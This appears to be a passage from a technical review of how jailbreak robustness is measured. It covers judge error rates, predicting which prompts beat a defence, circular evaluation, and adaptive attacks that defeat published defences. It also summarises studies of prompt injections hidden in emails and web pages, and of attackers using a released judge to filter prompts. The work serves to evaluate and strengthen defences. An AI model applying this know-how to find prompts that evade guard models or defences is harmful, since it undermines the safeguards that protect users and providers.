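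The estimator also needs error rates measured on answers similar to those in the benchmark being corrected. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* checked its automated judges against 859 human labels and found that the judges flagged 37.9% of the safe answers and missed 16.4% of the hazardous ones. Given these error rates, the estimator turns the benchmark's reported unsafe rate under attack, 18.65%, into an impossible −42%. With an FPR of 37.9%, even models that gave only safe answers would have scored about twice the reported rate. The judges' FPR must therefore have been lower in the benchmark than on the labelled answers, which came from only 15 requests.

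Restricting the corrected estimate to the range from 0 to 1 hides this problem without solving it. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within agreed limits, applies this restriction but uses the corrected estimate only as a sensitivity analysis and bases its main results on the uncorrected figures.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts on one model with error rates measured on another can make the estimate worse. Fiedler compared two models on biology exam questions with known answers. The first model was actually 4.8 points better. The judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much less accurate at marking the first model's answers than the second's, and the correction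 magnified the resulting gap in scores.

The remedy Fiedler prefers, called PPI++, starts from human labels for the model under test:

$$\hat\alpha = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the success rate among the answers that people labelled, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the success rates the judge reported on the test answers and on the labelled ones. If the judge is uninformative, the weight $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, which leaves the human average. In the biology test, the estimated lead was in the right direction but too large, at 14.9 points. The method needs a new set of human labels for each model, and presumably for each defence in a test of defences.

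Nguyen and colleagues note that false successes add up over repeated tries, just as real ones do. If the errors are independent, an FPR of 1% per answer becomes 63% per request after 100 tries. Using single-answer error rates to correct an ASR measured over many tries therefore gives the wrong result. Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged answers per request before counting the request as a success. At a precision of 22%, ten flagged answers would include at least one real success 91% of the time if the errors were independent, but answers to the same request are rarely independent.

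All these corrections fix averages but don't identify which individual labels are wrong, so cleaning a robustness judge's training set requires a better response judge.

### Newer ways to judge an answer

JailMeter, by Huang and colleagues, removes irrelevant text from an answer before judging it. One language model splits the answer into pieces, and a second selects the pieces relevant to the original request. Two more score the selection for relevance and brevity and send it back for improvement until the score stops rising. A final model judges whether the selected text fully answers the request. An apology or a fictional frame should therefore have little effect on the verdict.

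On the 330 answers without refusals, JailMeter was 97.3% accurate, with a precision of 93% and a recall of 95%. Only 73 of these answers were real successes, so always answering "failure" would have scored 78%. One method based on the guard model Llama Guard got exactly that score and found none of the successes. JailMeter's last step alone reached 87.9%, so the filtering adds about 9 points. This is strong evidence against the pessimistic audits, because these answers are also hard to judge. But Huang and colleagues built the test set themselves, using their own criterion and a single target model. In Mu's comparison on the same answers, JADES scored 95.2% and JailMeter scored lower, so JailMeter lost some accuracy when it ran on a different model.

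In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) reverse the judge's task by having a language model read only the answer and reconstruct the request that its content would satisfy. Another call generates five decoys, which are requests similar to the original that ask for something different. The model then compares the reconstruction with each decoy and picks which of the two matches the original request, or neither. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction wins most of the five comparisons.

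In the detective novel example, a diary entry that names no one might lead to the reconstruction "Describe the inspector's evening". That doesn't match "Who did it?", so the attack has failed, even if the chatbot sounds willing.

Davis and colleagues tested this on two sets of human labels with three language models as judges. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.15 on the first set and 0.22 on the second, compared with 0.34 and 0.41 for the StrongREJECT rubric. The method also made the results depend less on the choice of model. These are the success rates for one optimisation attack:

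| Method | Qwen 3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct yes-or-no question | 6% | 10% | 88% | 82 points |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 50% | 22% | 50% | 28 points |
| Semantic reconstruction | 48% | 36% | 42% | 12 points |

Each column is a separate run of the attack, so chance may account for part of the spread.

The method almost never mistakes a refusal for a success, but it misses many real successes, so reported success rates are too low. The average error was about 0.01 on refusals, 0.43 on full answers to the request and 0.52 on incomplete ones. The misses are mainly answers that reveal too little of the request, so a defence that merely made answers vaguer could again look as if it had stopped the attack. If the misses were spread evenly over prompts, they would matter little for a robustness judge.

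Semantic reconstruction is also hard to use at scale because it takes up to seven calls to a language model per answer, or nearly 7 million for the 982,500 answers behind the labels of Li and colleagues. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate JailMeter in one pass. It was still 95.2% accurate on their test set, so it is more practical for labelling on that scale.

None of these studies measured how a response judge's error rates change when someone adds a defence. Schwinn and colleagues name this as a limitation and expect some defences to make judging harder, such as training models to respond to unsafe requests with nonsense. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and attack. For a robustness judge, they should also be reported separately for each defence. Measuring an FPR of around 16% to within 5 points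 would require labelling about 210 failed answers for each combination of model and defence, or about 2,500 for the twelve combinations that Li and colleagues tested. Measuring the TPR would also require a set of real successes, which are hard to find when a defence works.

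## Predicting how robust a system is, instead of a prompt

A robustness judge predicts whether a particular prompt will work. A developer choosing between two models usually wants to know something else, namely how often each one fails over a whole set of attacks. For a model $M$ behind defence $d$, that is the average survival probability over the set:

$$S(M,d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i; M, d)$$

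This average is easier to predict than the individual results because errors on single prompts partly cancel. Suppose a predictor's estimate for each prompt has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.4, so that each estimate is of little use by itself. Over 300 prompts, the error of the average has a standard deviation of only $0.4/\sqrt{300}$, or 2.3 percentage points.

Only the random part of the error shrinks like this. If the predictor overrates every prompt on one system by 10 points, the average is also 10 points too high, however many prompts there are. An error of the same size on every system doesn't affect the ranking, but one that varies between systems can reverse it.

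Researchers in machine translation know both effects well, because they have long used automatic scores in place of human ratings. BLEU, for example, scores a translation by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one. For translations into English, *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (Wei, 2019) reports a correlation with human ratings above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single sentences.

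Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, examined the errors that don't cancel. They tested the best metric from a 2023 contest on 15 Chinese-to-English translation systems. The metric swapped the top two systems and gave 12th place to the system that people rated worst. A metric score of 0.7 corresponded to a human rating of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst, where 0 is perfect. A response judge whose error rates differ between models distorts a ranking in the same way.

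### A perfect ranking of systems with no information about prompts

In this made-up example, a tester runs the same 100 prompts against three systems. For each system, a proxy first flags the prompts it predicts will succeed.

| System | Prompts flagged | Prompts that succeeded | Successes among flagged prompts | Successes among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
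| B | 50 | 50 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| C | 90 | 90 | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

The proxy predicts every system's attack success rate (ASR) exactly, so it also ranks the systems perfectly. But on each system, flagged prompts succeed just as often as the others, so the flags don't help predict which prompts work on B.

Pooling the results hides this. Over all 300 system-prompt pairs, the proxy is right 214 times (71%), while always giving the same answer would score 50%. The whole advantage comes from flagging more prompts on the weaker systems. A tester who wants to measure how well the proxy tells prompts apart therefore has to calculate accuracy or AUROC separately for each system.

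A robustness judge's scores, by contrast, don't depend on the system, so even a perfect ranking of the prompts wouldn't distinguish system A from system C.

### Ranking models by their answers to plain requests

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) looked for a test that could replace a large set of attacks and use less compute. They ran six attack methods against 33 open models on 300 requests. Together, the methods produced 727 candidate prompts per request, for a total of more than 7 million attempts. An attack counted as successful if any candidate got an answer that two response judges both labelled harmful.

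The full set took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one GPU, or about six days per model. The simplest proxy, sending each request once with no jailbreak, took about one second per request, or five minutes per model. Beyer and colleagues also tried two attacks that use little compute but need more access to the model than an ordinary chat window gives. The table shows how well each proxy ranked models from six families. The third column is calculated from a second published correlation (Kendall's), ignoring ties.

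| Proxy | Rank correlation with the full attack set | Pairs of models in the right order | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.94 | 92% | 1 second |
| Embedding-space attack | 0.90 | 87% | 5 seconds |
| Prefilling attack | 0.79 | 81% | 1 second |

Plain requests also worked for ranking versions of Llama 3 saved at different stages of robustness training, so a developer could use such requests to choose which version to test fully.

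The proxy can't predict how often the attacks will succeed, though. Most models answered fewer than 15 of the 300 plain requests (5%). The exceptions were models so weak that the full attack set succeeded on nearly every request. Among variants of Llama 3, several of which had a plain success rate near zero, the linear correlation between the plain success rate and the full attack set's success rate was only 0.62.

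Small counts also make the ranking fragile. If a model answers 1% of plain requests, a test with 50 requests has a 61% chance of recording no successes, and a test with 300 has a 5% chance. If the model answers 0.1%, the chance with 300 requests is 74%. Beyer and colleagues recommend at least 50 requests and expect that minimum to rise as models become more robust.

They also tested only small models, which they describe as under 10 billion parameters (two are slightly larger), and added no filters or guard models. They ran the six methods with recommended settings, whereas a determined attacker would tailor them to each model. The high correlation may not hold for a large commercial model with several safeguards, which would probably refuse every plain request.

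#### When every plain request fails

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, tested four small open models that refused all 100 plain requests. The proxy scores all four models zero. But when they tried 18 fixed jailbreak templates, at least one template worked for every request on three of the models and for 77% of requests on the fourth, Llama 3.1. Part of the increase comes from repetition, because they sampled 100 answers for each combination of request and template.

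Kapoor and colleagues looked beyond whether a model refused and measured how likely it was to begin a harmful answer. They generated possible openings by following up to two of the most probable tokens at each of eight steps, then added up the probabilities of the openings that a response judge labelled harmful.

| Model | Plain requests | Highest value over 18 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.1% | 78% |
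| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.4% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 14% |

On plain requests, Mistral did far worse than the others, but with templates it did better than both Qwen models. Llama was the safest in both columns. Four models are too few to contradict the correlation of 0.94, but they show that a model's behaviour on plain requests can mislead even when the measure is much finer than counting successes.

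The same measure also works as a predictor for single prompts. Kapoor and colleagues compared it with the success rate over 100 sampled answers for 540 combinations of request and template, and found rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.73 depending on the model. These are well below 0.94, even though the predictor used the target model's own probabilities, which a robustness judge doesn't have. The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but we would expect averaging to produce a gap in this direction.

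### Placing a new model among tested ones

Another approach reuses the results of models that someone has already tested. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, start by sending the same $m$ prompts, called probes, to every model. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar content get similar vectors. The distance between models $a$ and $b$ is

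$$D_{ab} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert \mu_{aj}-\mu_{bj}\rVert^2}$$

where $\mu_{aj}$ is the average vector of model $a$'s answers to probe $j$. A technique called multidimensional scaling then places each model as a point in a space of, by default, eight dimensions, so that the distances between points match $D$ as closely as possible. The new model gets a point as well, and its ASR is estimated from those of the models around it, for example as the average of the nearest five. Nobody has to judge the new model's answers.

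Helm and colleagues collected answers from 79 models to 2,622 probes, most of them jailbreak prompts. They repeatedly picked 50 models at random to treat as already tested and predicted the ASR of the other 29. They compared these predictions with simple sampling, in which they judged the new model's answers to the same few probes and reported the share of probes that succeeded. They also tried a weighted average of the two estimates.

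| Number of probes | Geometry alone, compared with sampling | Weighted average, compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Error 3 points lower | Error 5 points lower |
| 10 | Error about 1 point higher | Error 2 points lower |
| 50 | Error 5 points higher | Almost the same |

If the true ASR is 50%, an estimate from five probes is off by 19 points on average, and an estimate from 50 probes is off by less than 6. The geometry helps most when there are few probes, so the best weighting gave the sample 11% of the weight with one probe and 73% with 50.

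Saving a few dozen probes per model matters mainly to a company that runs hundreds of configurations. Helm and colleagues also tested one small Gemma model under 100 system prompts, which gave ASRs from 22% to 80%. With ten probes per system prompt, ranking by the weighted average identified the most vulnerable quarter with an average precision of 0.73, compared with about 0.25 for a random order.

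#### What the predicted rate measures

The main results rely on a keyword judge, which counts an answer as a successful jailbreak if it has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. A harmless story or a page of nonsense therefore counts as a success. Helm and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers to 493 of the probes. The mean ASR was 51% with the keyword judge and 23% with GPT-4o-mini, and the two differed by an average of 29 points per model. This difference is much larger than the 5 points gained by using the geometry.

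The two judges ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87, and the geometry still helped at small budgets when GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the rates. The geometry may mainly detect refusals, since an answer's vector presumably reflects whether the model refused. But harmless probes predicted ASR about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, which suggests that the geometry captures something broader. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the harmless probes resembled the harmful ones in style, and cautious models may have refused some of them too.

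#### When neighbours are a bad guide

Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, proved that, with enough tested models, the score of the nearest one estimates a new model's score better than simple sampling with a given number of questions. The proof assumes that two models' scores differ by at most a constant times the distance between them, and that tested models can occur arbitrarily close to any new model.

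Their experiments on ordinary benchmarks show how much the budget matters. On mathematics problems, the average error with four questions was 10.5 points for the geometry and 16.7 for sampling. With 64 questions it was 7.0 and 3.9, so sampling was more accurate. On three other benchmarks the geometry was still slightly ahead at 64. On the legal one, sampling four questions was worse than guessing the average score of the other models (an error of 19.6 points against 9.3).

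Safeguards can break the first assumption. A guard model hardly changes the answers to harmless questions, but it can stop nearly every jailbreak prompt, as one did in a test by Alotaibi and Ahmed. With harmless probes, the method would place the guarded system next to the unguarded one and give it a similar prediction. Harmful probes would reveal the difference, but the prediction would still be poor if none of the tested systems had a guard. An average of neighbours also can't be lower than the lowest of them, so the method overestimates the ASR of any model more robust than all those tested before.

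### Matching the predictor to the question

A developer with ten saved versions of a small model can use plain requests to decide which ones to test fully, as long as some of the requests succeed. If the developer has cached answers from many similar systems, the geometry can give a rough ASR from a handful of queries. Neither method helps a tester choose which 50 of 1,000 jailbreak prompts to try on one chatbot. That requires a predictor for single prompts, such as a robustness judge, or a probe on the model's activations if the weights are available.

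An overall ASR also doesn't show which kinds of attack a system resists. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a mean ASR of 79%, and its ASR was at least 50% under each of the 30 attacks, so the mean describes it fairly well. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B had much lower means, but at least one attack usually worked against each of them. Averages are therefore least informative for the more robust models, where overlooking a single weakness matters most.

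Whether a particular prompt will beat a particular system depends on both. The simplest way to combine the two kinds of predictor is the Rasch model, which exam designers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions:

$$\Pr[\text{success}] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v+r)}}$$

Here $v$ is the system's vulnerability and $r$ is the prompt's strength. A system-level test could supply $v$, and a robustness judge could supply $r$. But the formula ranks prompts in the same order for every system, while the ranking of real attacks can differ between models. Predicting those differences requires a model that takes both the prompt and information about the system as input, with training labels from many prompt-system pairs.

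## What happens when the score is used to choose attacks and rate defences

A tester can use a robustness judge's score to sort prompts before testing, assemble a test set, compare attack methods, or argue that a defence is sound. Errors in the score that waste only a few tests when the tester is sorting prompts can make the verdict on a defence completely wrong.

### Four uses and the errors they tolerate

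Suppose a tester has 10,000 candidate prompts but can test only 500. If the tester sorts the prompts by score and tests the top 500, most scoring errors do little harm, because the test result replaces the score. Each false alarm wastes one test, and the scores needn't be calibrated. The harmful error is a low score for a whole type of prompt that works, because the tester never tries those prompts and so doesn't discover the mistake.

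Prompts chosen for a test set because they score highly should succeed more often than ordinary ones, and the increase can differ between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be, although its attacks were selected by test results instead of a judge's score. It reports a public contest in which people hid instructions in emails, files or web pages that an AI agent would read. About 272,000 attempts on 13 models produced 8,648 successes. The researchers then ran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks against every model.

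On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ASR was 8.5% over all attempts and 45% on the selected attacks. On Claude Opus 4.5, it was 0.5% and 2.5%. Selection also changed the ranking. Gemini was the most vulnerable model in the contest by a wide margin, but on the selected attacks Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) did worse.

How well the selected attacks work on other models also depends on which model they had beaten. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, but the 44 that had beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. A judge trained on successes against a weak model could therefore fill a test set with prompts that any strong model stops. Labels from the strongest available model would be better but are scarce, because only about 60 of 12,000 attempts on Opus succeeded.

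The judge's scores can be used to compare attack methods only if its errors are equal across those methods. That is unlikely for a judge trained on a single type of attack, given how badly Kirch and colleagues' probes did on new types.

Declaring a defence sound leaves the least room for error. The scores alone can't show that a defence is sound, because a prompt's score is the same for every defence. A tester could still argue that a defence is sound because it stopped every high-scoring prompt, but that argument fails if even one low-scoring prompt gets through, however accurate the judge is on average.

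### Circular evaluation

If an attack keeps only the prompts that a robustness judge approves, and a tester reports the share of approved prompts as the attack's success rate, the result is 100% even if the judge is worthless. Li and colleagues avoided this mistake by running the approved prompts on defended models, where the prompts succeeded for 51.9% of requests.

They were less careful with the response judge, using the same classifier to identify which prompts worked during the search and to calculate their default success rates. The table shows their results averaged over three models and six defences, first with that classifier as the response judge and then with GPT-4.

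| Attack | Default judge | GPT-4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 57.7% | 42.8% | −14.9 points |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 34.0% | 29.4% | −4.6 points |
| ReNeLLM | 29.8% | 32.4% | +2.6 points |
| AmpleGCG | 10.9% | 10.2% | −0.7 points |

The attack by Li and colleagues, which was built around the default judge, lost the most when GPT-4 replaced that judge. ReNeLLM, which used GPT-3.5 to judge its own attempts, gained slightly. Circular scoring would produce this pattern, and GPT-4's scores may also be biased towards ReNeLLM, since GPT-4 could share some of GPT-3.5's biases. But the attack by Li and colleagues came first under both judges, by 24 points under the default judge and 10 under GPT-4, so circularity seems to have exaggerated its lead but not created it.

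The GPT-4 figure may be too low because the attack stops working on a request at its first apparent success, even if that success is false. If GPT-4's verdict had determined when to stop, the attack could have continued past the false success and perhaps found a real one.

Rating a defence can be circular too, if its developer tunes it against the prompts the judge flags as likely to work. In a hypothetical example, 310 of 1,000 prompts beat a defence. The judge has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, so it flags 317 prompts, of which 248 work. The developer then adjusts the defence until it stops all 317.

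On the flagged prompts, the ASR falls from 78% to zero. But 62 unflagged prompts still work, so the ASR over all 1,000 falls only from 31% to 6%. The judge predicts that every prompt that still works will fail, so its sensitivity has dropped from 80% to zero.

Real defences show similar gaps when their designers concentrate on one type of attack. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defences, most of them designed around machine-optimised prompts. They used 100 readable jailbreak prompts from public sources, not adapted to these defences. A likelihood filter flagged none of 3,000 records, and a monitor that follows whole conversations missed 88% of successful jailbreaks. A defence that randomly changes characters in the prompt raised the attack success rate.

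### Why the best-scoring prompt is worse than it looks

Picking the highest score out of many also picks out lucky errors. Suppose that each prompt's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. For a prompt with score $y$, the expected true value is then

$$y\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

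If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent advantage is real. The table shows how far above average the best-scoring prompt's true value is expected to be, in standard deviations of the true value.

| Number of prompts | Appears to be | Really is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 above | 1.1 above |
| 100 | 3.5 above | 1.8 above |
| 1,000 | 4.6 above | 2.3 above |
| 10,000 | 5.4 above | 2.7 above |

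The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the score's error has the same variance as the true value, the score's standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the true value. Measured in standard deviations of the true value, the top-scoring prompt of 1,000 would then appear to be 4.6 above average and really be 2.3 above. Choosing with a perfect score would give a prompt 3.2 above average, so the noisy score is still useful. With four times as much error variance as true variance, the top-scoring prompt would appear to be 7.2 above average and really be only 1.4 above.

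The log-odds of survival can follow a normal distribution, unlike the probabilities themselves, which lie between 0 and 1. If a typical prompt has a 1% chance of success, and the true log-odds and the judge's errors in estimating them each have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 1,000 prompts appears to have about a 50% chance, but its true chance is typically about 9%.

Selecting attacks by test results has the same problem if each attack is tried only once. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. Retesting the selected attacks removes this bias if the tester reports only the new results.

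#### From reward models to robustness judges

The formula for the expected true value comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use it to train chatbots or to pick the best of several answers. To avoid paying for many human ratings, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers with the small models and measured the quality of those answers with the large one.

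For the best of $n$ answers, true quality followed the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small model and its training data. Quality rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and then falls, even though the small model's score keeps rising. They chose this form using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

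Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they would halve the gains rather than reverse them. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the small model's score becoming unreliable on answers unlike those in its training data. A long search guided by a robustness judge could likewise end with prompts that score very well but work worse than those it found earlier. Schwinn and colleagues found that human-rated harm stayed flat during optimisation, which would fit this, though the way they selected answers might also explain it.

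A newer result shows how the amount of training data limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the achievable true gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $K$ measures how strongly the selection favours high scores (about $\log n - 1$ for the best of $n$). The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the comparisons can't help more than picking the best of those answers would. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

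Aouad and colleagues also tested real reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest gain, although $\log M$ without the square root fitted nearly as well. If the same law held for a robustness judge, ten times as many labels as Li and colleagues used would raise the achievable gain by only about 10%. The analogy is loose, because Li and colleagues' labels are verdicts on single prompts, not comparisons.

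### When successful prompts are rare

A judge's precision depends on the share of prompts that survive, $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to the judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The 31% in the top row is about the average ASR that Li and colleagues' unfiltered search achieved against defended models.

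| Prompts that survive | Prompts flagged | Flagged prompts that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 31.7% | 78% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% |

When about 31% of prompts survive, the judge flags almost exactly that share, but only because its false alarms and misses happen to cancel out. When one prompt in a thousand survives, it flags a hundred times as many prompts as survive. Its specificity would have to be 99.92% for half of its flags to be right at that survival rate.

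Even the 0.8% is too high, because it is based on the judge still flagging only 10% of failing prompts. If a stronger defence replaces a weaker one and the prompts stay the same, the judge still flags 31.7% of the prompts, so at most one flagged prompt in 317 (about 0.3%) can be a success.

The best-defended systems of 2026, such as the two with no universal jailbreak in the *AI Security Leaderboard*, are in this range or beyond it. In January 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers* with improved guard models. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Individual prompts may therefore have succeeded more often.

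If only one prompt in 198,000 worked, the example judge would wrongly flag about 19,800 prompts and have an 80% chance of flagging the one that worked. Direct tests are also less informative when successful attacks are rare. An earlier version of Anthropic's system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, there would still be a 12% chance of finding no more than one in 198,000 independent attempts, so the new system's lower rate could be luck. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

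When successful attacks are rare, the judge remains more useful for sorting prompts than for its other uses. If one prompt in a thousand succeeds, a tester working in random order needs about 1,000 tests to find a success. Testing only flagged prompts reduces this to about 126, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't fall against the new defence.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

All the calculations so far use fixed prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported an ASR near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences, and Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand.

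The ASR against the defence MetaSecAlign rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96%. Against the optimised suffix by Zhou and colleagues, it reached 98%, compared with 6% or lower in their own tests, though the models may have differed. PIGuard, a filter, had the lowest ASR of the defences with a reported rate, at 71%. Automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of cases, while the participants in a human contest together succeeded in all of them.

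These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defences on different benchmarks. They also gave the attackers large budgets, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how large a budget that would take. A defence that fails under those conditions may still stop casual attackers.

A smaller study, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), found a smaller gap. It took the highest ASR that any attack achieved against each defence and averaged these figures over the defences. On a small Qwen model, this average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1, it rose by 11.5 points.

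Selection may account for part of the increase. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they call a "vulnerable subset". The highest of several rates measured on 40 cases is also likely to overstate the true rate. If six attacks each had a true ASR of 35% and their results were independent, the highest measured rate would average about 45%. The result agrees in direction with that of Nasr and colleagues, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

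#### Why a judge can't foresee this

A test with fixed prompts and a test with adaptive attacks measure different quantities. For $n$ requests and a defence $d$ on a given model, they are

$$A_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i; d), \qquad A_{\text{adaptive}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x \in X_i} s(x; d),$$

where $s$ is the survival probability, $x_i$ is the existing prompt for request $i$, and $X_i$ contains every prompt that the attacker could find for that request. Suppose that $X_i$ contains 1,000 prompts for each request, and the defence stops all but one. A random prompt then succeeds 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who finds the exception succeeds every time. A judge that always predicts failure is right about 99.9% of these prompts and completely wrong about the attacker.

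Scoring all 1,000 prompts wouldn't solve this. The exception depends on the defence, but the judge gives the same prompt its highest score for every defence. Its training labels come from prompts that people wrote before seeing the new defence, so they contain no information about how an attacker will respond to it.

A different kind of judge could take a description of the defence as input and be trained on the results of adaptive attacks. Its labels would then depend on the attackers' skill and budget, which can make a large difference, as the gap between 69% for automated search and 100% for people shows.

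### Correcting the score with a tested sample

A judge's score can still help estimate an ASR if the tester also runs a random sample of prompts, including low-scoring ones. For example, if 5% of 10,000 prompts beat the defence, the same judge as before would flag 1,350 prompts (13.5%). Using that percentage as the ASR would give an estimate 2.7 times the true rate.

The tester now draws 200 flagged and 200 unflagged prompts at random and runs them. If 59 of the flagged prompts and 2 of the unflagged ones succeed, the corrected estimate is

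$$0.135\cdot\frac{59}{200} + 0.865\cdot\frac{2}{200} = 4.8\%.$$

Each group counts in proportion to its share of all the prompts, so the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. A better judge makes the estimate more precise. In this example the standard error is 0.8 points, compared with 1.1 for 400 prompts drawn without using the score. Getting the error down to 0.8 without the judge would take about 770 tests.

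Testing only the flagged prompts would miss a fifth of the successful attacks, and the tester would not know if the judge were missing many more. Also testing a sample of low-scoring prompts lets the tester estimate how many the judge misses.

A tester with a fixed number of answers can best estimate an average by running as many different prompts as possible once each. To decide whether one particular prompt works, the tester has to repeat it, because *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* found that answers to the same prompt vary.

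For a well-defended system, the sample leaves the success rate of unflagged prompts uncertain. If 300 of them all fail, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, by the usual 95% limit of about $3/n$. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a success. The judge can't reduce the number of tests needed, because the sample comes from prompts it did not flag.

The sample also covers only existing prompts, not those an attacker would write after studying the defence, and its results include any mistakes the response judge made. Developers therefore still need people and automated attackers to attempt new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a contest that Gray Swan has repeated several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

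### Releasing a judge

A robustness judge reduces the number of prompts that both attackers and defenders have to test, but low recall is less of a problem for attackers. It also helps attackers avoid detection, because they can discard weak prompts on their own computers instead of sending them to a provider that might notice and block the account.

Releasing a judge also lets attackers look for working prompts that it scores low, and a developer who uses the judge to decide which prompts to patch could miss these. Li and colleagues used their judge to train a model that writes jailbreak prompts, and others could do the same. They made their code public, and their preprint doesn't discuss misuse.

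The main argument for publishing is that untested defences create false confidence. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their automated attacks, but think withholding the results and methods would be more dangerous. This argument is stronger for publishing an attack than for publishing a judge, because a successful attack proves that a defence has failed, while a judge's high score is only a prediction that someone still has to test by running the prompt.

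Publication can be partial. Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software and 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen but not against any closed model. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full data to government institutes in the UK and the US. The developers of a judge could similarly publish its error rates and test design, let outsiders submit a limited number of prompts for scoring, and share the model only with those who run defences.

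The judge by Li and colleagues appears too weak to save an attacker much work against a strong system, so the stakes are modest. Restricting access becomes more important as judges improve, especially if a judge is trained on successful attacks against the best-defended models. A restricted judge's error rates would still be worth publishing, because they help defenders decide how far to trust it and would help attackers much less than the judge itself.
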